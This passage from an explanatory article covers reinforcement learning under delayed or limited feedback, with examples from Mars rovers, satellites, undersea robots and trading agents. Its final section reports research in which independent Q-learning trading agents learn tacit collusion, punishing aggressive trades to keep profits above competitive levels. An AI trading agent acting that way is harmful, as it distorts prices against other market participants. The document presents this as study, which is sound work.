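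Rover drivers also reviewed the plans and made small changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not received, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers adjusted the route there. People therefore contributed to the route, although NASA introduces it as one made without input from human route planners.

The second drive took two and a half hours, long enough for a radio signal to make nearly four round trips. But a rover normally receives commands only once a sol, so its onboard software would have had to catch any mistake during the drive. The operators protected the rover mainly by judging the route in advance, since a later penalty could not free it if it got stuck in sand.

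This protection depends on what the simulation contains. Two of the rocks that jammed Perseverance's steering in 2023 were mostly buried. The same turn might have passed in a simulation that included only the visible part of each rock.

Engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time they spend planning routes, though two drives are too few to confirm this. If they are right, this would shorten the human part of the delay, which is usually much longer than the signal's travel time.

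### Controllers that trained on the ground and flew in orbit

Two recent experiments used reinforcement learning to control machines in orbit, but neither agent learned there. Researchers trained each neural network in a simulator on Earth, where distance could not delay the rewards, before using it in space.

On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory tested its controller on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. For this experiment, called APIARY, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) rewarded the simulated robot for moving closer to its target position and angle, and penalised it for moving fast. They also varied the targets and, in some runs, the robot's mass, so that the network would not depend on one set of conditions.

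Astrobee attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes on the station. Its first attempt to dock failed when its position error exceeded a set limit. The onboard software then switched to the robot's standard controller, which held it still. A human operator started a second attempt, and the robot docked successfully even though it had lost contact with the ground. The learned controller was less accurate than the standard one, but it kept the robot's movements within the normal limits for success.

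Chapin and colleagues could not determine why the first docking failed. They suspected the robot had misjudged its position, perhaps because the station moved. If so, an agent that learned from the failure would have lowered its rating of steering commands that may have been reasonable. Even a prompt penalty would have caused this error, because the agent would still have had to work out what the penalty was for.

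The second experiment, *LeLaR*, used InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched in January 2025. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn the satellite using three spinning wheels. When a motor speeds up one of these wheels, the satellite turns the other way. The simulator gave the network a high reward for pointing within about one degree of the target, a smaller one for getting closer, and a penalty for turning away.

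The team first tested a network in orbit on 30 October 2025. The wheels worked well enough alone that the researchers dropped a planned second set of controls. They then retrained the network on the ground with stricter limits on how fast the satellite could turn, and uploaded the new version. Feedback from space therefore influenced training through the researchers, who changed the simulation and the reward.

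The retraining took a billion simulated steps. InnoCube makes one control decision a second, so the same amount of practice in orbit would have taken almost 32 years. It would also have exposed the satellite to every mistake the network made while learning.

Even in simulation, the researchers had a credit assignment problem. Their original design used both wheels and magnetic coils, but the coils turn the satellite so weakly that one wheel command can cancel hundreds of coil commands. This made it hard to tell which coil commands had helped. The researchers therefore held each coil command for ten steps and gave it the total reward from all ten. The flights did not test this method because the learned controller used only the wheels.

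In orbit, the satellite's wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for several seconds, which the simulation had not included. Over six repeats of the same turn, the satellite reached the target every time, but took an average of 69 seconds to settle within one degree, compared with 37 seconds in simulation. InnoCube's standard controller met the same one-degree goal on only three of seven turns, but its designers had not tried to make it that precise.

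A separate program, the Safety Cage, would have switched the controller off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second about any axis. Switching it off was safe because InnoCube can tumble freely and still collect enough solar power. Stopping is not always so safe, since a rover that stops halfway up a sandy slope may still slide.

### Dividing credit among several rovers

Future missions might send a team of small rovers instead of one large one. If they learned from a shared score, each rover would have to work out how much of it came from its own actions. Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer (2014), in *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration*, propose giving each rover a difference reward:

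D = G(all rovers) − G(all rovers except this one).

Here G is the value of what the team achieves, so the difference reward is the value that would be missing if the rover had not taken part.

Suppose two rovers can study rock A, worth 10, or rock B, worth 6, and studying the same rock twice adds nothing. A local reward would give each rover the value of the rock it studied.

| Choice | Team value G | Local reward, rover 2 | Difference reward, rover 1 | Difference reward, rover 2 |
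|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both study A | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Rover 1 studies A, rover 2 studies B | 16 | 6 | 16 − 6 = 10 | 16 − 10 = 6 |

Under the local reward, rover 2 does better by staying at A, because moving to B would cut its reward from 10 to 6. Its difference reward would instead rise from 0 to 6 if it moved, which is exactly what the team would gain. The two changes are always equal when the other rovers' choices stay fixed, because a rover's actions cannot change the term that leaves it out. If both rovers moved to B at once, however, each would again earn a difference reward of 0, so they still have to learn which rover should go to which site.

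Giving every rover the full team value would also favour the right choice, but that reward would be hard to learn from. When rover 2 moves to B, rover 1's reward rises from 10 to 16 even though rover 1 has done nothing new. In a team of 100, one rover may be responsible for only 1% of the reward it receives.

Yliniemi and colleagues compared these rewards in a simulation with one valuable site on one side and many minor sites on the other. Teams that learned from the difference reward performed best, and they still did well when each rover could sense only its immediate surroundings. The team reward lost much of its benefit under that restriction. The local reward discouraged rovers from crossing the ground leading to the valuable site.

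Difference rewards divide credit fairly among the rovers, but they don't remove the delay from Earth. A rover can compute its difference reward immediately only if scientists have already supplied a formula for G and the rover knows what its teammates have done. If two rovers study rock A from opposite sides without detecting each other, each will credit itself with 10. If scientists have to look at the pictures to decide what a rock was worth, G and every difference reward will arrive after the next planning shift.

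### Explaining a correction instead of scoring it

A late score also contains little information. If a rover receives −2 for a turn it made two sols ago, it learns that the turn was bad but not why. It may need to make many more bad turns to learn what they have in common.

The computer scientist Loizos Michael proposes a kind of feedback called machine coaching, in which the system explains how it reached a decision and a person responds to that reasoning. The person can therefore correct how the system decides as well as what it decides.

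For example, a rover might report that it turned on the spot because its next target was to one side. The coach could reply that it should not do this beside a rock, because most of the rock may be underground. If the rover gives this exception priority over its old rule, it can apply the exception at the next rock, even if its route or other behavior has changed since that turn. A reply that arrives 43 hours late is then almost as useful for future decisions as a prompt one, though it can't undo any damage from turns made in the meantime.

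Perseverance's team made much the same correction after the steering faults of 2023, reducing turns on the spot in that terrain. But engineers applied the rule to their own plans rather than teaching it to the rover. Coaching a rover directly would require a program that can report its real reasons and accept new ones. LeLaR's controller is a file of about 105 kilobytes containing the network's layout and numerical weights, with no obvious place to insert a written rule about rocks. The coach's explanation could also be wrong or too broad. Unlike a mistaken score, which affects the rating of one turn, a mistaken rule could stop the rover from turning near any rock until the next message arrived.

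## Undersea explorers that ask for rewards over a slow link

The main limit on guiding a robot under the sea is how much data the link can carry, whereas on Mars the long wait for a reply limits guidance. Radio fades quickly in sea water, so a robot without a cable has to send its data as sound. *Streaming Scene Maps for Co-Robotic Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Girdhar, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes an acoustic link that peaks at about 10 kilobits a second over one kilometre.

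A link can be slow in two ways. Bandwidth is the amount of data it carries per second, and latency is the time a signal takes to get across. Both affect how long a robot waits for a judgement:

time to an answer = round-trip signal time + message size / bandwidth + judging time

Sound travels about 1.5 kilometres a second in sea water, so a signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach a ship one kilometre away and return. Lindzey, Jakuba and colleagues report in *CoExploration for Adaptive AUV Survey* that sending a small, blurry colour picture of 3,632 bytes takes about 40 seconds. If a scientist needs two seconds to judge the picture, the explorer gets an answer about 43 seconds after it starts sending. Halving the file would cut that to about 23 seconds. At Mars's average distance from Earth, a signal's round trip takes 25 minutes, however small the file.

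### A scientist who can judge only a few pictures

*Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) describes a robot that photographs the sea floor while a scientist waits at the surface. Each photograph counts as 1 if it is interesting and 0 if it is not. The robot aims to collect as many different interesting photographs as it can before the mission ends.

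Only the scientist can tell which photographs are interesting. Jamieson and colleagues assume that the scientist can't write the criterion as a formula, which the robot could otherwise compute on board. The scientist also can't supply a full set of examples in advance, because nobody knows what the robot will find. The robot therefore can't work like the AEGIS program on Mars, which relies on criteria set before the mission.

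The robot takes photographs much faster than it can send them, so most go unjudged until the mission is over. It treats the missing rewards as unknown rather than zero.

Jamieson and colleagues describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see part of the state. The robot knows where it has been and what it photographed, but not what the scientist would think of the photographs it hasn't sent. That opinion is the hidden part of the state, whereas in many such problems the hidden part is something in the surroundings.

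At each step, the robot takes a photograph, updates its model of the sea floor and plans a route. If it isn't already waiting for an answer, it also picks a photograph to send. It keeps moving while it waits, and it replans when the answer arrives. Each answer refers to a known photograph, so the robot can tell what the reward is for.

### Describing a picture in a few numbers

To plan a route, the robot has to predict which places will be interesting. Predicting the pixels of a future photograph is impractical. Pixels are also a poor measure of similarity, because a small change in light can alter thousands of them without changing what the photograph shows.

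Jamieson and colleagues therefore propose describing each photograph as a mixture of topics. A topic is a set of visual features that tend to occur together, such as those of sand or branching coral. The program finds the topics itself during the mission, without being given their names. Neighbouring parts of the sea floor usually look alike, so the program can also estimate the mixture at places the robot has not visited.

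The robot then trains a reward model to predict the scientist's answer from the mixture. The experiments used logistic regression, which multiplies the amount of each topic by a weight, adds the results and converts the total x into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose coral has a weight of 3 and sand a weight of −2. A photograph that is 70% coral and 30% sand has a total of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5, so the predicted probability that the scientist will find it interesting is 0.82. A photograph that is 10% coral and 90% sand has a total of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18.

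Such a simple model can learn from few answers, because the number of answers it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of topics. With the topic model that Jamieson and colleagues recommend, the number of topics grows only logarithmically with the number of photographs. If the link allows one answer for every 20 photographs, the number of answers rises from 5 to 500 between the 100th photograph and the 10,000th, while the number of topics only about doubles.

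The scientist still has to see the photograph, because they can't judge it from a list of unnamed topics. Girdhar and colleagues had earlier tried sending a map of the topics to the surface. Their program gives each small patch of sea floor one pixel, coloured by its main topic, and compresses the result as an ordinary image file. The scientist can request sample photographs to find out what a colour stands for. Engineers can adjust how finely the program divides topics, which changes the map's detail and the file's size. The researchers tested the mapping with data from a 10-by-10-metre patch of reef and in a tank containing stones, artificial seaweed and a crab, but had not yet used a scientist's preferences to steer the robot.

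### Choosing which picture to send

The simplest rules ignore what the photographs show. The robot can pick an unsent photograph at random, or send every tenth or twentieth one. Either way, it may ask several times about the same stretch of sand.

Another common rule is to send the photograph whose answer is most uncertain. For a yes-or-no question, this is the photograph whose predicted probability of a "yes" is closest to 0.5. But an uncertain photograph can be so unusual that its answer would hardly change the predictions for any others. The information-gain rule avoids this by estimating how much each possible answer would reduce the model's uncertainty about similar photographs.

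Jamieson and colleagues' own rule favours the photograph whose answer is likely to improve the route most. The value of sending a photograph is

h(z) = E[R(τ′; D′) − R(τ; D′)].

Here z is the photograph's topic mixture, D is the set of answers so far, and D′ is D with the new answer added. The robot would follow route τ based on D and route τ′ based on D′. R is the number of interesting photographs the model predicts along a route, and E is the average over the two possible answers, weighted by the model's probability for each. The value is the expected improvement from being able to change route after hearing the answer.

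To compute the value of asking about a photograph, the robot temporarily labels it as interesting, retrains its model and plans again. It records how much better the new route is than the old one, then repeats the process with the opposite label. If neither answer would change the route, the value is zero.

For example, suppose the robot can follow a ridge or a gully, and each route passes ten places it could photograph. The model gives each place on the ridge a 0.4 chance of being interesting, so it predicts 4 interesting photographs there. The gully is full of sponges like those in one unsent photograph. The model gives each place there a 0.3 chance, so it predicts 3. Without an answer about the unsent photograph, the robot follows the ridge.

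| Scientist's answer | Chance | Ridge | Gully | Best route | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.3 | 4 | 6.5 | Gully | 2.5 |
| Not interesting | 0.7 | 4 | 1.5 | Ridge | 0 |

The value of sending the sponge photograph is 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.75. Suppose the robot also has a photograph of black pebbles with a predicted chance of 0.5, and neither route passes any pebbles. This photograph is more uncertain, but the value of sending it is zero because the answer would not affect the choice of route.

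Jamieson and colleagues call this quantity regret, but it is the robot's estimate, calculated from a model that may be wrong. The true regret depends on which route was best, and the robot can't determine that during the mission.

### What the simulations found

Jamieson and colleagues compared four rules: random, regular, information gain and regret. One set of tests used 30 artificial maps of 100 × 100 pixels, each with its own mixture of topics and pattern of scientific interest. The other set used a single topic map, based on experts' labels for a photograph of a real reef, with 30 patterns of interest.

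The researchers ran 69,120 simulations of 300 steps each, with 36 trials on each of the 30 maps for every combination of rule and bandwidth. The robot started without any answers and moved one pixel per step. At every step, it generated 50 random routes of five straight segments each and followed the one with the highest predicted reward.

At every bandwidth, robots using the regret rule collected at least as much reward as those using any other rule, and up to 17% more than those using the next best. Adapting the route at all made a much larger difference. Adaptive robots collected up to 29.7% more reward than robots that swept back and forth along preplanned paths when bandwidth was very low, and up to 230% more when it was high.

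Choosing good questions helped least when answers were very frequent or very rare. If an answer arrives after almost every step, the scientist judges nearly every photograph, so it hardly matters which one the robot sends first. If each answer takes 150 steps, the robot receives the first one halfway through the mission and the second at the end, when it is too late to use. The choice matters more at rates in between, such as one answer every 20 steps, when the robot can ask about only 15 photographs but still has time to act on most of the answers.

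The information-gain rule produced a more accurate model of the scientist's interests than the regret rule, but the robot collected less reward with it. Some of its questions improved predictions about places the robot was unlikely to visit. Jamieson and colleagues suggest using information gain to train a model before a mission and regret when the robot has to learn during the mission. The robot's choice of questions also determines what it learns, so the regret rule's narrower model could be a drawback if the scientist wanted to reuse it elsewhere.

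The simulations don't separate low bandwidth from high latency. The researchers simulated a low-bandwidth link by making each answer take longer to arrive, and the robot had to wait for each answer before asking its next question. With a wait of 60 steps, it received at most five answers in 300 steps. On a link with the same delay but plenty of bandwidth, it could send a photograph at every step. The first answer would still take 60 steps, but about 240 answers could arrive within the 300 steps.

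The regret rule also values every answer as if it arrived immediately. In these tests, the routes were only 25 pixels long, so an answer that took 60 steps came too late to affect the route the robot had requested it for. It could still help with later routes, but the rule did not count that benefit. A version for distant robots would need to consider only the choices that remain when the answer arrives.

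The simulated scientist was also easier to learn from than a real one would be. The chance that a photograph was interesting depended only on its topic mixture, and the robot measured that mixture without error. A real scientist might be looking for a rare crab on ordinary-looking sand. If the topic model groups the crab with the sand, the robot can't learn to tell them apart, whatever questions it asks.

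### Later work and tests at sea

The regret rule can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose the ridge is now predicted to yield 5 interesting photographs. Five of the gully's ten places contain sponges and five contain sea fans, and each place has a 0.3 chance of yielding an interesting photograph, for a predicted total of 3. If the scientist says sponges are interesting, the chance at each sponge site rises to 0.65, but the gully's total rises only to 4.75, so the robot stays on the ridge. The same is true of sea fans, so each question alone has a value of zero. But if the scientist found both interesting, the gully's total would be 6.5 and the robot should switch.

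*Enabling Human-Multi-Robot Collaborative Visual Exploration in Underwater Environments* (Jamieson, 2024) addresses this short-sightedness, which can make earlier methods underestimate the value of a question. The thesis introduces a risk-based rule for learning, with as few questions as possible, which kinds of sea floor contain the most targets. Combined with a new reward model and route planner, the rule found 25% to 75% more targets than standard surveys. The robots were simulated, but the reef maps and targets came from real data. The thesis also describes a way for several robots to match their topics, so that an answer about one robot's photograph could help the others.

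Lindzey and colleagues tested a simpler form of cooperation at sea in 2022, on five dives with an underwater vehicle called NUI. People chose which pictures they wanted, and the vehicle did not learn from their choices. On one dive, the team looked for two sunken cars. NUI first mapped the area with sonar, but the ship was some distance to one side and the acoustic link worked poorly. The team had to move NUI closer to the ship before it could send a usable map. The cars were easy to distinguish only at the map's finest resolution, one metre per cell.

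The team then sent NUI to photograph an unexplained bump on the map. They requested a picture from the moment they thought NUI had passed over the car, saw a hint of something in one corner, and asked for earlier pictures until they found the car. The software sent each picture in stages, starting with a blurry version, so the team could usually tell whether it showed the car after one or two successful transmissions. One requested picture never arrived, probably because of a software fault combined with a poor connection.

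This trial suggests that people can make useful judgements from very small files. It also shows a difficulty that the simulations left out, since the operators had to correct for errors in NUI's estimate of its own position before sending it back to something they had seen on the map. A robot with the same errors could correctly learn that sponges were interesting but look for them in the wrong place.

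Girdhar's group at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) has since tested an exploring robot, CUREE, on a reef in the US Virgin Islands. Over three expeditions between 2022 and 2024, it repeatedly identified the same area around a large pillar coral as a centre of activity. Fish were nearly 25 times as dense there as on the rest of the reef, according to WHOI's *Autonomous underwater robot discovers hidden coral reef "hotspots"* (2026). CUREE counted fish with its cameras, homed in on animal sounds from up to 80 metres away and followed a barracuda. The trials show that a robot can find interesting places by itself, but they don't test whether it can learn a scientist's interests over a narrow link, because researchers had chosen in advance which signs of life it would look for.

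### Keeping the reward at the other end

Jamieson and colleagues' robot learns a reward model so that it can choose its own route. In *Remote Action Generation*, Kobus and Gündüz (2026) instead propose a controller that receives the rewards and does the reinforcement learning. A remote machine, the actor, carries out the actions without ever receiving a reward. At every step, the controller sends it a short message that steers its next choice.

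The controller could send the action itself. This takes one bit if there are two actions, but an action made up of six continuous controls takes 192 bits if each is a standard 32-bit number. Kobus and Gündüz's method, GRASP (Guided Remote Action Sampling Policy), uses fewer bits because the controller's policy is partly random. If the policy is to turn left 90% of the time, left turns only have to occur with that frequency, not at particular steps.

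The actor has its own policy, which serves as a guess at the controller's, and the controller keeps an identical copy. Each step then works as follows:

1. Both machines use the actor's policy to generate the same list of random candidate actions. They can do this without communicating because their random number generators start from a shared seed.
2. The controller gives each candidate a weight, P / Q, where P is the action's probability under the controller's policy and Q its probability under the actor's. It draws one candidate at random, with higher weights more likely to win.
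3. The controller sends the position of the winner in the list, and the actor carries out that action.
4. After a batch of steps, both machines train their copies of the actor's policy to imitate the chosen actions.

Suppose the controller's target probabilities are 0.9 for a left turn and 0.1 for a right turn, while the actor's policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A left turn then has a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and a right turn has a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. If the list is right, left, left, right, the total weight is 4 and the left turns account for 3.6 of it, so the controller picks a left turn 90% of the time. Other lists can give different odds, but the error shrinks as the list gets longer.

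GRASP uses a version of this draw from *Algorithms for the Communication of Samples* (Theis and Yosri, 2021) that selects early positions more often without changing how often each action is chosen. The controller can then use short codes for the early positions, which reduces the average message length.

### How many bits a message takes

The cost depends mainly on how far the actor's policy is from the controller's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is the average of log₂(P / Q) over the controller's choices. In the example,

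D = 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Kobus and Gündüz give an upper limit on the average message length:

D + log₂(D + 1) + 4 bits.

For the two turns, the limit is 0.53 + 0.61 + 4, or about 5.1 bits. Sending "left" or "right" directly would take one bit, so the limit does not guarantee any saving here. It covers very different kinds of policy, and the actual number of bits can be much lower. If the two policies match exactly, the first candidate is always chosen and the ideal number of bits is zero, although the formula still gives 4.

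The constant of 4 comes from the proof and is not a fixed number of bits added to every message. *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (2026) reduces it to 2.45 in a similar formula based on the average information in a message. *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (Li, 2026) replaces the last two terms with log₂(I + 2) + 1, where I is that average information. If the actor's 50–50 guess matches the controller's average behaviour across all situations, and every situation is as predictable as the one above, I is also 0.53. Li's limit is then about 2.9 bits, still more than one.

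The constant matters less for complicated actions. If D is 10 bits, Kobus and Gündüz's limit is about 17.5 bits, while sending six continuous controls takes 192. But the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with D, and in this example it is at least about 2¹⁰, or 1,000. Theis and Yosri explain that splitting an action into parts reduces the computation, but each part adds its own overhead to the message.

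GRASP therefore depends on the actor imitating the controller. If the actor kept guessing 50–50 while the controller became certain that left was the correct action, D would rise to one bit and the method would have no advantage over naming the action. In Kobus and Gündüz's experiments, messages needed almost no bits at first because the two policies started out identical. The number of bits rose when the controller began to learn faster than the actor could imitate it, then fell again as the controller's policy settled.

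### What GRASP saved

Kobus and Gündüz tested GRASP on nine simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Atari games. In most cases, the controller learned about as well as it did with the other methods. The savings depend on the comparison:

| Compared with | Average saving |
|---|---|
| Sending the action, all tasks | 12-fold |
| Sending the action, continuous controls only | 50-fold |
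| Sending the reward as a 32-bit number | 41-fold |
| Sending the reward as a 16-bit number | 21-fold |

The saving was much smaller when there were few actions. The pole-balancing task has only two, so naming one takes one bit. With one common learning program, GRASP used 82.8 times less data than sending a 32-bit reward, or about 0.39 bits per step. That is well below the theoretical ceiling, but only 2.6 times less than naming the action.

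The 50-fold figure depends partly on using 32 bits for every continuous control, which is more precision than many motors need. Rounding the controls would shrink the advantage. Rounding rewards to 16 bits also shrinks the advantage, and it did not harm learning, so the 21-fold saving is a fairer comparison than the 41-fold one. Rounding rewards to 8 or 4 bits often harmed learning.

Kobus and Gündüz also calculated message lengths from the probabilities of the chosen positions instead of sending messages over a real link. An average of 0.39 bits per message is possible in theory, but an actor that has to decode each message before it moves will usually need at least one bit. Real messages also need extra data to mark where they begin and end. Grouping messages for several actors could reduce this overhead, but a single actor can't group its own messages because it needs each one before its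 next step.

### Why fewer bits don't shorten a long delay

GRASP assumes the controller has access to the same current state as the actor. This is reasonable for traffic lights or a power grid, where a central computer may already receive the necessary measurements. But the undersea robot's state includes its camera image, and sending even the blurry 3,632-byte version takes about 29,000 bits. Saving a few dozen bits on each command would make almost no difference if the robot first had to send a picture at every step.

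The two machines also have to keep identical copies of the actor's policy. If the actor misses a message and trains on a different action, its next list of candidates may differ from the controller's, and the same position in the two lists could then refer to different actions. A real system would need a way to detect lost messages and resynchronize the copies, which would use more bandwidth.

The method is unsuitable for long delays because it needs a message at every step. A rover at average Mars distance would have to send its state, wait 25 minutes for a position in the list, and then act, so it could make only about 58 decisions a day. If it kept moving while it waited, each instruction would apply to a place it had already left. Sending time-stamped rewards would use more data but might work better, since delay affects rewards less than commands.

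The actor's imitation policy partly solves this problem. After training, it usually performed almost as well as the controller's policy, with a gap of less than 9% in every test except the Atari game Breakout, where the gap was about 15%. A robot could train near its controller and then travel with the imitation policy. It would no longer need a message at every step, but it would get no corrections if it reached terrain unlike any it had trained on.

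## Automated trading, where the agent acts before anyone can judge

A rover's operators may wait hours to learn what it did, whereas a trading program receives its profit or loss within milliseconds. But a person needs minutes to months to judge whether the trading was prudent or lawful, and even someone who reacts within a second can be 10,000 decisions late.

Profit therefore serves as an interim reward. The agent learns from it immediately, and the designers hope it will match the slower human judgement. Profit matches that judgement well in some trading tasks and badly in others.

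### Selling a large order

Suppose a fund wants to sell 10,000 shares within two minutes. It can place a market order, which sells immediately to whoever is offering to buy. A large market order uses up the highest bids, so the last shares sell for less than the first. The fund can instead place a limit order, which sets a minimum price but may not find a buyer in time.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*, Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns (2006) trained an agent to balance these risks. At up to eight points during the sale, the agent set a new limit price for all the remaining shares, based on how many were left and how much time remained. When time ran out, the program sold whatever was left with a market order.

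The reward compares each sale with the mid-price at the start, which is halfway between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. If the mid-price was $20.00, a sale might go like this:

| Shares sold | Price | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | $19.99 | −$60 |
| 3,000 | $19.97 | −$90 |
| 1,000 (forced sale at the end) | $19.90 | −$100 |
| Total | | −$250 |

The shortfall is $250 on shares worth $200,000, or 0.125%. Each reward arrives with the sale that earned it, but an agent that asks for too high a price early on may have to sell more shares cheaply at the end. To account for this delayed consequence, the researchers worked backwards. They first calculated the cost of the forced sale for each number of shares left, then found the best price at the decision before it, and so on back to the start.

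The shortfall also includes luck. If the whole market drops by 10 cents during the sale, the agent can lose up to $1,000 even if it trades well. Such movements largely average out over many sales, and a year of training data contained about 45,000 two-minute periods for each stock.

They tested the agent on six further months of data for Amazon, Qualcomm and NVIDIA shares, and compared it with a strategy that sets one well-chosen limit price, waits, and sells the rest at the end. The agent's costs were 27% to 36% lower when it considered only the time and shares left, and at least 50% lower when it also considered market conditions. The imbalance between the number of shares buyers wanted and the number sellers offered predicted costs but hardly helped reduce them, because the best price to ask was the same whatever the imbalance.

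The shortfall is a good interim reward because it measures almost exactly what the fund wants. But Nevmyvaka and colleagues assumed that other traders would not react to the agent. This assumption matters when several agents learn in the same market.

### Quoting prices on both sides

A market maker continually offers to buy and sell a company's shares, and earns the difference between its two prices. For example, if it buys 100 shares at $99.50 and sells them at $101.00, it earns $150. If only the purchase goes through, it holds 100 shares, known as its inventory, and loses money if the price falls.

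Spooner, Savani and colleagues (2018) found in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* that profit was a poor reward for this task. Agents trained on it tended to build up large inventories and bet on price movements. Such bets can pay off for a while, so the agent may receive high rewards for trading that a risk manager would have stopped.

The researchers therefore reduced the reward for gains on inventory but counted losses in full. If I is the number of shares held and Δm is the change in the mid-price, the new reward is

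r = earnings from quotes + I × Δm − max(0, η × I × Δm),

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Earnings from quotes measure how far above the mid-price the agent sold and how far below it the agent bought.

Suppose the agent holds 1,000 shares and η is 0.6. If the price rises by 5 cents, the agent gains $50, but the formula removes 60% of it and leaves a reward of 20. If the price falls by 5 cents, the reward is −50. When both movements are equally likely, the average reward for holding the shares is zero under the plain profit reward and −15 under the new one. The agent benefits from holding them only if the chance of a rise is above 50 / 70, or about 71%. Reducing gains and losses equally would not have this effect, because rewards of 20 and −20 still average zero. The researchers also tried that, and it made the agent's problems worse.

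They trained and tested the agents on 2010 market data for ten European shares. The table shows the average daily profit for five of the shares, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. Profit is measured in units of 10,000 times the share's average gap between buying and selling prices.

| Share | Plain profit reward | Reduced reward for gains |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | −12.45 ± 155.31 | 13.88 ± 10.60 |
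| Vodafone | 6.65 ± 37.26 | 9.63 ± 6.94 |
| ING | −11.01 ± 343.28 | −6.74 ± 68.80 |
| GSK | 13.45 ± 29.91 | 9.59 ± 10.72 |
| Santander | 39.59 ± 255.68 | 5.79 ± 13.24 |

The new reward increased average profit on five of the ten stocks and reduced it on the other five, but it made daily profit steadier on all ten. On HSBC, the agents moved from large, one-sided inventories to small ones as η rose from about 0.05 to 0.1. The final agent, which also used a better description of the market, held an average of 104 HSBC shares, compared with 2,678 for a simple strategy that quoted at fixed distances from the mid-price. It also made more profit on HSBC than that strategy, though it lost money on two of the ten stocks.

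The best value of η varied from share to share, so this reward engineering is ad hoc. Later researchers have adjusted the formula. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) adds a penalty that grows quickly with inventory and a reward for trading at good prices. In a comparison over 150 trading sessions, *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that Spooner and colleagues' reward produced the second-highest profit but controlled inventory poorly. Rewarding profit alone did much worse on both measures, which supports the original diagnosis.

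A designer can also make the reward for inventory arrive sooner without changing the goal. If the reward counts only cash, an agent that buys 100 shares at $10 receives −1,000 immediately and may not learn until the end of the session whether the purchase was wise. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead values the shares at the current mid-price after every step. This is a form of potential-based shaping, in which the added rewards cancel out over time, so the best policy stays the same. The reduced reward for gains does not cancel out and is meant to change the best policy.

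### Which learning agents trade in real markets

These results come from simulations built on past market data, but firms have begun to use learning agents in live trading. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, that major digital platforms have begun to offer trading bots based on it, and that leading hedge funds are increasingly adopting AI. They give no performance figures for any of these systems. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a broader shift from programs that carry out people's trading decisions to programs that make the decisions, most recently using large language models.

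Learning during live trading is slow and expensive, so hedge funds often train execution agents in simulated markets first. If a firm then stops updating the policy, the agent does not receive a compliance officer's later objection as a reward. Engineers have to change the program or retrain it, as was done with the InnoCube satellite's controller.

### Two traders who learn not to compete

The reward for market making needed changing because profit gave the agent too little reason to avoid risk. Dou and colleagues studied a problem that arises even when profit is measured promptly and accurately and is exactly what each firm wants. They simulated a market in which two agents trade on information that others lack.

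In each period, the agents trade a new asset, such as an option about to expire, and know what it will be worth at the end of the period. Noise traders place random orders. A third group of investors ignores news about the asset and buys more when its price is below the long-run average. A market maker sets the price based on the orders it receives. The agents can buy an undervalued asset at a profit, but the more they buy, the more the price rises.

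A simplified example shows why the two agents might prefer to limit their buying. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If they buy three units each, the price rises by $6 and they earn $6 on every unit.

| Agent 1 buys | Agent 2 buys | Agent 1's profit | Agent 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
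| 4 | 3 | 20 | 15 |

When the agents compete, each buys four units, because neither can then do better by changing only its own order. If they acted as a cartel (a group that limits competition to share higher profits), they would buy three each and earn more. But each would be tempted to buy a fourth unit, which would raise its own profit from 18 to 20 and reduce the other's.

Dou and colleagues' agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run return from every action in every state. Each agent could see the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value, and chose from 15 order sizes. It therefore had 46,500 estimates to learn. Its reward was its own profit, with a discount factor of 0.95. The agents could not communicate or see each other's orders.

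The researchers ran 1,000 independent simulations for each set of market conditions. Each simulation ran until neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods in a row, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. They measured profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the cartel level. When there was little noise trading and many investors ignored news, the agents averaged about 0.75, with profits about 10% above the competitive level. In the simplified example, 0.75 would mean a profit of 17.5 each instead of 16.

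To find out what kept the agents from competing, the researchers forced one of them to trade more aggressively for a single period. That agent made extra profit at the other's expense. In the next period, both agents traded aggressively and earned less than usual. They reacted more weakly the period after, then returned to cautious trading.

In the simplified example, such a reaction can remove the incentive to buy a fourth unit. An agent that buys it gains 2 immediately. If both agents then buy four units in each of the next two periods, each earns 16 per period instead of 18. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent loses 2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.95² ≈ 3.7, which is more than it gained.

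The agents needed the previous price to detect aggressive trading. When the researchers hid it from them, the agents' extra profit fell to zero. This is good evidence that the agents' reactions to price sustained the high profits in this market.

### Extra profit from a learning error

The agents also earned more than the competitive profit when noise trading was heavy, but for a different reason. When the researchers forced one agent to trade aggressively in this market, the second did not react. Random orders moved the price so much that the second agent could infer little from it about what the first had done.

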